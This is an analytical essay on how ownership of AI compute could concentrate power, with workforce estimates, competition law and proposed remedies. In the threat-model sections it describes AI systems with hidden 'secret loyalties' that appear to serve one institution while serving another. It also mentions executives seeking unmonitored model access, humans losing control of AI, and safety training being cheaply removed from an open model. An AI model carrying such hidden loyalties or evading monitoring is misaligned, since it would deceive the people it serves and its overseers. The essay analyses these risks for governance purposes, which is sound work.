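Forethought considers people's ability to refuse orders one of history's most important checks on power. AI could remove it as follows.

1. AI systems become able to do most of the work for which companies, ministries and armies now need people.
2. Compute limits how many of these systems can run, so whoever has the most compute can have the largest workforce.
3. The systems obey whoever is in charge, even when a person would refuse.
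4. Important institutions replace so many of their staff that human refusal no longer matters.

Forethought's report identifies three risk factors for a coup if AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence. The first is that the head of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal only to themselves. The second is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve an institution but serves somebody else. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match. Exclusive access makes the other two worse, since auditors with weaker tools might miss a loyalty hidden by someone with better ones.

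Access to frontier AI could narrow both across projects and within them. Forethought expects fewer projects to survive as training costs rise, because frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly in that it costs an enormous amount to develop but little to supply to one more customer. Within each project, many researchers now need the latest model to do their jobs. If AI did those jobs, perhaps only a few executives or officials would still use the latest model.

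Step 4 is the hardest to reach. A company with ten million AI researchers still has no police or army, and Forethought says the two loyalty problems depend on governments and armed forces using the systems. Armed forces have good reason to be careful about that, but Forethought argues that they may also fear falling behind an enemy, and that a crisis could rush them.

### How many workers a million H100e could run

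Published figures make it possible to put rough numbers on step 2. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The size of an AI workforce is then

AI workers = tokens the chips can write per day ÷ tokens needed for one human workday

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text AI chips can generate. It covers 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. The researchers adjusted their calculation to match tests on real hardware. Since 40% of 20 million H100e is 8 million, dividing their results by eight gives the estimated output of a million H100e.

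Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number of tokens in a workday in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, which comes to about 240,000 tokens. The second is based on GPT-5, which typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million per eight-hour workday.

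The table shows how many AI workers a million H100e could run. The rows differ in how many tokens the model reads for every 1,000 it writes.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 | Workers at 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 2.5 billion | 900 million | 270 million | 27 million |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 750 million | 270 million | 81 million | 8 million |
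| 128,000 (long agent session) | 63 million | 23 million | 7 million | 0.7 million |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. The 240,000 column is probably too generous, because it assumes a model needs no more tokens than a person, and GPT-5 needed several times more. A reasonable middle case is a typical coding agent that uses 2.5 million tokens per workday, which gives 26 million workers.

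That number falls quickly under more realistic assumptions. The best closed models are larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per token, and if half of that price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, it costs about 3.75 times as much to run. A million H100e could then support 7 million AI workers. If the developer kept half its chips for training and experiments, it could run 3.5 million workers, and if it could spare only a tenth of its chips for them, it could run 700,000.

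The calculation also assumes that every chip assigned to the work runs day and night, and that older chips generate as many tokens per H100e as Blackwells, which they probably don't. On the other hand, each "worker" does a full workday seven days a week, so 3.5 million of them equal about 4.9 million people who work five days a week. Software and hardware are also improving. Li's growth figures imply that each H100e could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

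Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's 480,000 H100e in 2025 could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. That is about 15 million workers per million H100e. This agrees with the earlier calculation, but the two are not fully independent because they use the same figures for tokens per workday. A different method, which divides the chips' speed by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers on OpenAI's chips, or about 200,000 per million H100e.

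More compute can also let AI systems think faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Such a company could do a year of thinking in about a week, though its experiments and factories would not speed up as much.

The largest assumption by far is that AI can do the whole job. Epoch AI says OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because its models could do only some of their tasks. Anthropic also runs about 30,000 research agents, far fewer than its chips should be able to run by this estimate. Either the agents use far more compute than the estimate assumes, or something else limits their number, such as the time people have to supervise them.

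If AI could do whole jobs, a few million AI workers per million H100e would still be a lot, since the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. But everyone else's chips would run AI workers too. If companies had equally good models, each one's share of the AI workers would match its share of the compute used to run them. To outnumber everyone else's AI workers, OpenAI would need to go from about 11% of the world's compute for running AI to more than half, or have a model that did far more with each chip.

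### Deciding who else may have AI

An owner of compute could also gain power by refusing to supply it, even if the owner had no good model of its own.

1. Businesses, public services and other developers come to depend on AI as they already depend on electricity.
2. An owner can cut off a customer at a cost it is willing to bear.
3. The customer cannot get enough compute elsewhere.
4. The customer gives in, and no court or regulator stops the owner.

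A company that rents out compute already has some of this power over the developers that rent from it, and in a shortage it doesn't need a large share of the market. SpaceX had less than 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it could charge Anthropic and Google several times the usual rent. This power over prices is very different from control over what Google does.

Step 3 is the most likely to fail. No company owns much more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, so a customer that one owner turns away can try the others, unless supply is tight everywhere or the owners act together. Even a customer with no access to a data centre could run an open model on its own hardware. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A model that far behind may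 be good enough for a hospital's paperwork, but not for a developer trying to compete at the frontier.

A government can close off the alternatives much more easily because it can bind every owner with one rule, as Beijing did when it held up imports of Nvidia's chips. This route therefore seems more likely to give extreme power to a government than to a cloud company.

### When governments need companies more than citizens

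80,000 Hours describes how governments could stop serving their citizens without anyone staging a coup. Besides their duty to the public, governments have selfish reasons to look after people, because healthy, content people are more productive, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. AI could weaken those reasons.

1. AI does so much of the work that wages fall, and most income goes to the owners of AI and compute.
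2. Governments come to rely on a few companies for their revenue.
3. They put those companies' interests ahead of their citizens'.
4. Voters cannot make them change course.

Step 1 could move a lot of money, since workers earn about half of world GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 5% from taxes on AI companies. If wages fell by two-thirds and taxes on AI companies replaced the lost revenue, those companies would provide 45% of the government's revenue.

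The companies would not necessarily be in charge. A government that gets nearly half its money from three firms has a strong motive to control them, and it writes the laws they operate under. Step 3 is therefore doubtful, and if it fails, the result could be either a healthy democracy or a government that no longer needs anyone's consent. Both outcomes have occurred in countries with oil. Saudi Arabia's rulers depend little on taxing their citizens' wages, and the state owns and controls the oil company. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

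80,000 Hours expects elections to continue in this scenario but to matter less. If the economy changed completely between one election and the next, voters would always react too late, and lobbying and misinformation could also distort their choices.

In a more extreme version, a company or country outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a company produces 1% of world output and doubles its production every year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's after t years is

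(1 ÷ 99) × (2 ÷ 1.03)^t

The company would overtake the rest of the world combined after about seven years and reach 99% of world output after about fourteen. 80,000 Hours considers this unlikely because several conditions would have to be met. To outgrow the world, an actor would probably need to start with more than half of world output, and would have to give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. A company starting from 1% would need to keep growing through years in which governments could tax, regulate or break it up.

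All of this would be easier if the public didn't understand what was happening. 80,000 Hours calls this epistemic interference, one of three dynamics it describes along with power grabs and economic forces. For example, people might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours considers epistemic interference the least studied of the three, and the experts it consulted disagree about which matters most. In its invented scenario, a US president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the compute for American AI systems under one company. Economic models produced by that company's AI predict collapse, and the president drops the proposal.

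### Separating ownership from use

The four routes depend on different kinds of control. Two hypothetical ways of dividing the world's 20 million H100e show the difference. In Landlord World, one company owns 80% of the chips and rents them in equal parts to a thousand unrelated organisations. In Tenant World, a thousand unrelated companies own equal parts of that 80%, and a single developer rents all of those chips.

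At 7 million AI workers per million H100e, the developer in Tenant World could run 112 million workers, while each tenant in Landlord World could run about 112,000. A private lead or a dominant AI workforce is therefore a danger mainly in Tenant World, even though chip ownership there is spread very widely. No single owner could restrain the developer, since each supplies only 0.08% of the world's compute. Hundreds would have to withdraw their chips together, and their contracts might not allow it.

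The company in Landlord World has the power to refuse, and it collects most of the rent. How dangerous it is depends on how quickly its contracts let it take back its compute. If it could end them all on 90 days' notice, it could take over the whole 16 million H100e in three months and, with a good enough model, become the developer in Tenant World. If the contracts ran for five years and a fifth of them expired each year, it would get back 3.2 million H100e in the first year, and the tenants and their governments would have time to respond.

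The real world is closer to Landlord World, but with five large owners instead of one. Use of compute is spread more widely than ownership, and long leases help keep it that way. SpaceX's 90-day clauses, by contrast, would let an owner that also trains models quickly take back a large block of compute.

### Who would give the orders

A company can't have ambitions of its own, so any claim that compute makes Google or OpenAI powerful raises the question of who would make the company's decisions.

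While a developer leases chips, it directs the work done on them and controls the model, so it is better placed than the chips' owner to use a private lead or an AI workforce. At companies that both own chips and develop models, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, management controls both the chips and the models.

Sometimes one person can decide who that management is. Many technology companies have given their founders shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. A founder who holds a fraction s of all the shares, every one of them with ten votes, has this share of the votes:

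10s ÷ (1 + 9s)

If some of a company's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, a shareholder who owns all the ten-vote shares has a majority of the votes with just over 9% of the total shares, and 60% of the votes with 13%. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through such shares while owning well under a fifth of the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes at Alphabet through similar shares. Anthropic's founders will also have a majority of the votes, but their control is limited because a trust can appoint most of the directors. Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share, and no single shareholder controls either company.

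A founder with a majority of votes can choose directors and survive a revolt by investors, but engineers can still refuse an order they think is criminal. Today a founder who wanted to misuse a company's AI would need many employees to help or keep quiet. If AI replaced most of those employees, voting control would come much closer to personal control of everything the company's chips could do. Forethought thinks a chief executive might also demand unmonitored access to the most capable models, perhaps by arguing that monitoring slows work down. It thinks employees would find this hard to prevent.

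A government has authority over all of these people. It can regulate the owners and developers in its territory, buy their services on its own terms, or merge their work into a national project. Forethought takes that last possibility seriously because a US congressional commission has called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought also counts heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI projects, among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Unlike a company's chief executive, a head of state could start with legal command of an army.

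Protecting against one group is therefore risky if it strengthens another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Chan and colleagues describe a government using a badly designed safety power to slow research at every company except the one it favours. In the United States, where most of the largest compute owners and AI developers are based, a president who escaped the control of Congress and the courts could in principle command more compute than any company owns.

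### Rivals, states and imitators

Several strong companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, might keep one another in check. If one of them tried to use AI against a government, the others could help detect and defend against the attempt. Forethought agrees that this lowers the risk considerably, and suggests that systems from different developers could monitor one another. The protection lasts only while the companies remain similarly capable and independent, and it is weaker against a head of state with authority over all of them.

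States also keep the power to use force. A gigawatt data centre is easy to find and needs a grid connection, so the police could shut it down in an afternoon. That seems enough to stop a company that openly defies a government, and it makes a sudden corporate takeover hard to imagine today. Force is a weaker safeguard if the company has persuaded key officials not to intervene, or if the police and army depend on its AI. It gives no protection if the person abusing power commands the police.

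Capabilities also spread quickly, as Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models showed, and Chan and colleagues accept that this diffusion could help preserve checks on power. But the comparison covers only released models, so it cannot show how far ahead a developer's private systems are. A rival that copies a model also still needs chips to run it. If the rival can run only 10,000 copies of an equally good model, a company that can run 10 million has a thousand times as much AI labour. Diffusion therefore weakens the argument about a private lead more than the argument about an AI workforce.

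In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether anyone could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Their argument is about countries, but much of it applies to companies too. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could overpower one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which take time to build however good the designs are. Countries that fell behind could also steal the leader's models, which today's security could not reliably prevent, or sabotage its data centres.

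One objection is that very fast progress could carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the faster AI improves, the more likely people are to lose control of it, in which case no human group would hold the advantage. That is a reason to expect less concentration of human power, though losing control of AI would also be dangerous. Their argument is strongest against complete world domination, the standard they set. Taking over one country would require a much smaller lead, particularly for someone who already held high office there. 80,000 Hours thinks taking over the country with the best AI could be an important step towards extreme power concentration.

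Together, the objections make a sudden seizure of power by a chip owner look unlikely. They are much weaker against a slower process in which a government and a few companies come to depend on each other and both replace people with AI.

### How seriously experts take the risk

The largest recent survey of specialists on this is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which panelists answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries on the panel, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause by 2030.

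| Power centralisation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity if current practices continue | 3.47 out of 5, fourth-highest of the 24 risks |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | 18.0% (95% interval: 12.1–24.8%) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with practical, cost-effective safeguards | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their top three concerns | 23.5%, second only to weapons and cyberattacks |

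One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The experts judged infrastructure providers, including the owners of compute, to be the least vulnerable to AI risks in general, and gave them comparatively little responsibility for dealing with those risks. They assigned most of it to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments.

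The 18% is not an estimate of the chance of extreme power concentration. The study's category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert worried mainly about inequality could have given it a high rating. The study's definition of "catastrophic" is also broad. It includes a lasting authoritarian takeover, but also financial losses above $100 billion, less than Alphabet plans to spend on data centres and equipment in 2026.

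The sample probably leaned towards people who were already worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of those whose invitations the researchers could track took part. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. They also note that the panel disagreed more about power centralisation than about older risks such as cybercrime.

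## What restrains the owners of compute and what has been proposed

Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a regulator could start by asking those five how most of it is used. If each owner instead held the equivalent of a thousand H100 chips, the regulator would have to ask about 14,000 owners to cover the same share. But a government also finds it harder to impose anything on a company that accounts for much of the country's investment and runs software for its ministries. Spreading ownership would make the owners easier to resist but their compute harder to monitor, and strict regulation could give the regulator too much power.

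### Compute as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the source of much of the case for regulating AI through its chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count chips, suppliers can refuse to deliver them, and only a few companies can make them.

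Governments could use these properties in three ways. They could find out who is training large models, for example by making cloud companies report it. They could steer compute towards uses they favour, such as university research. And they could enforce rules, for example by having a cloud company cut off a developer that fails a safety audit. Sastry and colleagues would have a regulator decide whether to cut off a developer, because the cloud company makes more money by continuing to rent to it.

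The paper also calls this kind of control a "double-edged sword". A government that can stop any large AI project can stop its opponents' projects, and a company that captures the regulator can have its competitors' projects stopped. Sastry and colleagues worried mainly about regulation centralising power, because they thought control over computing was still "fairly widely distributed". That was true of computing in general, but much less true of AI chips. When the paper appeared in early 2024, the five largest owners already held 63% of AI compute.

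The safeguards they suggest include excluding small-scale and consumer hardware, reviewing the thresholds regularly, and giving those affected proper legal procedures. They also discuss multiparty control, in which several bodies must approve a very large training run before it can start, so that no single official could use the power alone. But each body could block a project for its own reasons, and all of them would need confidential information to judge it.

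Chip-based regulation also weakens over time, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. This is a serious problem for rules meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, but less serious for rules against concentrated power, because an actor that wants to run far more AI than everyone else will still need far more chips.

### What the law reaches in late 2026

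Everyone who owns or uses compute is subject to criminal law, tax law and policing. The measures aimed more specifically at cloud companies and AI developers are narrower.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Preliminary finding in June; final decision planned for November | Owners, as sellers of cloud services |
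| UK commitments on cloud switching | Voluntary; next review in spring 2027 | Owners, as sellers of cloud services |
| UK case on Microsoft's business software | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 | One owner, through its software |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Developers |

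Competition law applies to owners of compute mainly when they buy another company or treat customers and rivals unfairly. It does not stop a company from growing by building, which is how the hyperscalers got most of their compute. Their shares are also smaller than those usually treated as dominant. US courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market, and the European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%. Google, for example, has about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

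The Digital Markets Act gets around this problem by imposing duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. In June 2026, the Commission provisionally concluded that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure were gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's thresholds for users and revenue (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission pointed to the high cost of switching and found that AI tools now influence which cloud a business buys (TMTPost, *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*). A draft decision would make the designation final in November (Stan, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, 2026). The companies would then have six months to comply.

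The Act forbids gatekeepers to use their business customers' private data to compete with them, so designation would help a developer that rents from a competitor. The Commission could also require the companies to unbundle their services and make those services work with rivals' products, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. However, the Act's duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not cloud services. The case also does not cover Google, the largest owner of AI compute.

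The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been gentler. It ended a long investigation by concluding that competition in cloud services was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA*). In March 2026, it accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft instead of opening a formal case under its new powers. By October, both had stopped charging customers to move their data to another provider and had linked their data centres to Google's (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*). The CMA has not ruled out a full investigation, and it was still collecting evidence on switching in early December (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*).

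The CMA has also proposed tougher rules for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due in February (*Proposed decision*, 2026). It wants to examine how Microsoft licenses that software to rival clouds, and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. These measures may help an insurance company that wants to leave Azure a good deal, but they will help a frontier developer much less, because long contracts and the chip shortage make it harder for a developer to switch providers than data fees do.

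No regulator has undone a partnership between a compute owner and a developer. The FTC's study of three such partnerships ended in warnings, and the CMA reviewed the same three and decided none qualified for a merger investigation. Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

The state laws on frontier AI apply to whoever trains the model. SB 53 covers developers that train with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Google and Meta fall under it as developers, but a company that only rents out chips does not. The developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million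 for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Alphabet made about $1 million in operating profit every three and a half minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. These summaries could reveal some dangerous private leads, but the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack. A company would probably not have to report that its chief executive was quietly using its best model to gain influence over a government.

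Premise 5 is largely right about the laws written for AI and cloud computing. They don't limit how much compute one company can own, and they restrict what it can do with that compute only to prevent certain unfair practices and catastrophic accidents. Lenders slow down the weaker builders, but they don't ask what the chips will be used for. The restraint on a company that tried to seize power today would be ordinary law and a state able to enforce it.

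### Changing who owns the chips

Publicly owned compute is the most popular answer to premise 1, and governments have already built some. The table compares two public supercomputers and one European plan with private fleets at the end of 2025.

| Fleet | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI in Bristol, UK (opened 2025) | 0.005 |
| JUPITER in Jülich, Germany (opened 2025) | 0.024 |
| Five planned EU "gigafactories" | about 1.15 |
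| Anthropic's use | 1.19 |
| OpenAI's use | 1.74 |
| Google's ownership | about 5 |

JUPITER, which cost about €500 million, has 0.5% as much AI compute as Google. The five gigafactories would be larger, with about 100,000 chips each, or 1.15 million H100e in all if each chip does the work of 2.3 H100s. Those chips would cost at least $41 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. The EU has planned a fund of €20 billion, so private partners would have to pay much of the rest. If the sites opened at the end of 2027 and Anthropic's fleet kept quadrupling every year, the sites together would have about a sixteenth as much compute as Anthropic.

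The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot that began in 2024, offers researchers time on government supercomputers and cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft. California's SB 53 provides for a public cloud called CalCompute, but the state has to find money for it first. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that universities that depend on a few providers may drift towards research that suits those providers' platforms.

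Public compute on this scale will not change who leads, but it can help outsiders check the leaders' claims, which takes much less compute. At the rough estimate of 7 million AI workers per million H100e, JUPITER could run about 170,000 AI workers if AI could do whole jobs, and an audit office or a court might do a lot with a tenth of that. Building a public fleet to rival OpenAI's would cost about $80 billion just to match what OpenAI had in 2025, and it would give frontier compute to a government that already controls an army.

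A limit on any one company's share would address premise 1 more directly, and in a fast-growing market it would not require anyone to sell chips. Suppose the limit were 20% of the world's AI compute. Google had 25% at the end of 2025, with 5 million of 20 million H100e. If it stopped adding chips while everyone else's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall to 20% after

ln(20 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 0.3 years

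which is less than four months. The cost would fall on those who wanted the chips Google didn't install, including Anthropic. Afterwards Google could grow only as fast as the rest of the industry.

A limit on how much compute a firm may hold is likely to fail in deciding which chips count as that firm's. A special purpose vehicle owns more than a gigawatt of the TPUs that Anthropic leases, so a limit on ownership would not count them as Anthropic's. It would also permit the Tenant World scenario, in which a single developer uses 80% of the world's compute and owns none. A limit on use would cover that developer, but not SpaceX's right to take back compute it has rented out. The rule would therefore need to count both the compute a firm owns and the compute it uses, in every country where an owner might build.

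A US export rule issued in January 2025 would have stopped some cloud companies from placing more than 7% of their AI compute in any one country outside a group of close allies. In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. The rule would have limited where companies put their compute rather than their market share, but it would have relied on officials being able to count each company's compute.

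### Changing what owners may do

Some critics would leave the large fleets intact but forbid their owners to develop models. For example, Google would have to separate DeepMind from its cloud business. The separation targets premise 4, because an owner with no lab of its own has less reason to deny compute to a rival's lab or to take its chips back. It also affects premise 3, since DeepMind could no longer count on Google's profits to fund another attempt after a bad year.

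Separation would be costly for Google, which designs its chips and models together. Premise 1 would still hold, because the same five companies would own the same chips.

An American law of 1906 shows how such a rule can fail. Railways that owned coal mines could deny wagons to rival mines, so Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it only held shares. Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic, so a separation rule for AI would also have to cover shareholdings.

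AI developers may oppose forced separation from the firms that own compute, because it can reduce their funding even if it makes them more independent. In November 2024, the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies as part of a case about online search. Anthropic objected that it would lose an important investor, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025.

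A less drastic proposal is an equal-access duty, which would require an owner to offer compute to outside developers on the same terms as to its own lab, much as telephone companies have had to connect their competitors' calls. The duty targets the power to refuse described in premise 4. American courts would probably not impose it under existing law. In 2004, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving rivals poor access to its telephone network, partly because forced sharing could weaken the incentive to build. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) cites the case as an example of courts rewarding the builders of new networks with control over them.

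Requiring equal prices also does little to protect outside developers when the owner rents to its own lab. Suppose a year's use of a gigawatt costs the owner $12 billion to provide and is worth $40 billion to any developer, and the owner charges everyone $50 billion. An outside developer would lose $10 billion by renting it. The owner's lab would record the same loss, but its payment would stay within the group, which would gain $28 billion overall. A regulator would therefore have to set the price as well as require that it be equal, and setting it too low during a shortage would discourage construction that might end the shortage.

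A minimum notice period would be simpler to enforce. Marciniak argues that a company's private decisions threaten people's rights most when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can review them. If SpaceX had to give a year's notice and its reasons before taking chips back, its tenants would have time to find other chips, and the reasons could give them grounds for a complaint. But SpaceX rented out so much compute partly because it could take it back quickly, and with a longer notice period it might have kept some of those chips idle.

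### Changing what others can see and use

The least demanding proposal is to require companies to report their compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required them to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and outsiders have relied on rough estimates since then. The top of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's compute, for example, is two and a half times the bottom.

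Reports would be more useful for judging power if they covered who can use the chips, how soon the owner can take them back, and what share of them the company uses for its own AI research. Such reports would strengthen the checks in premise 5 by providing earlier warning, though they would not stop anyone by themselves. They could also leak, and Sastry and colleagues point out that detailed records of data centres and training runs would interest both competitors and foreign spies. If companies report only to the government in secret, the government learns the most, and it is the actor best placed to misuse compute. Publishing each company's totals while keeping exact locations confidential would avoid much of these problems, since rivals already have rough estimates of the totals.

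Sharing frontier capabilities more widely would reduce the private lead described in premise 4. The most open way to share them is to publish models' weights. Vincent and colleagues doubt that this would spread power enough, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because people need capital to make use of an open model. Publishing weights also removes the developer's control over misuse. Researchers cited by Sastry and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

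Developers could instead give the same early access to a limited group, such as auditors, legislatures, courts and rival labs' security teams. A legislature with the same AI tools as the president would be much harder to deceive. Members of the group would have to keep the model secure. If the developer or the head of government chose the members, those who most need access might not get it.

Vincent and colleagues think regulation alone will fail because AI companies have too much political influence, and they prefer to use data as leverage. Journalists, researchers and other producers of information would form large groups and negotiate with AI companies over how their work could be used and what they would be paid. If the groups could withhold data that developers needed, they would have a say without owning chips. But OpenAI could afford a large licence fee more easily than a start-up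 could, so bargaining might spread the income from AI while leaving fewer developers. Bargaining would also have less effect on developers that train mostly on AI-generated data.

### Would more owners mean more danger?

Breaking up the largest owners could speed up the AI race. If owners already overbuild out of fear of one another, as Cahn argues, ten rivals might hurry more than five. Ten would also find it harder to agree on a safety rule. A comfortable lead also lets an owner delay the release of a dangerous model, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos largely to itself.

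Breaking up the five companies would do little to intensify the AI race, because each is already racing. It could also slow construction, since smaller companies would find it harder to borrow the tens of billions of dollars that a frontier data centre needs. There is a stronger objection to merging the developers that use the five companies' compute into one project, which would end the domestic race but leave a single leadership with nearly all the AI.

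The worry about spreading dangerous capabilities applies mainly to sharing models. Splitting a cloud company in two does not give anyone a new dangerous capability, but it gives regulators one more company to watch, perhaps with a smaller security team. Of the remedies discussed here, publishing weights spreads dangerous capabilities the most, and reporting and notice periods spread them the least.

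### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what the models can do. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. For these reasons they want many kinds of defence against AI risks, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

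If they are right about the pace, gaining extreme power through an AI workforce would take much longer, because ministries and armies could need many years to replace their staff even with excellent models. Voters, courts and unions would have time to react. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, which suggests that open-ended work remains hard to automate. METR, however, found that AI had already sped up research at Anthropic, and a developer with a private lead could act without waiting for the rest of society to adopt AI.

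Resilience against concentrated power would mean, for example, that a tax office used AI from several suppliers and kept enough trained staff to do its work without any of those suppliers. This protects the public whether the threat comes from a company, a president or a foreign government, without anyone having to predict who will gain the most power. But it costs money every year, and a department under pressure to save will be tempted to keep one supplier and dismiss the staff.

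A tax office can use several AI suppliers only if several survive, and they give little protection if they all rent compute from the same owner. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. Hospitals bought generators in case the power failed, but governments also regulated what electricity companies could charge and required them to serve customers they might have preferred to refuse.
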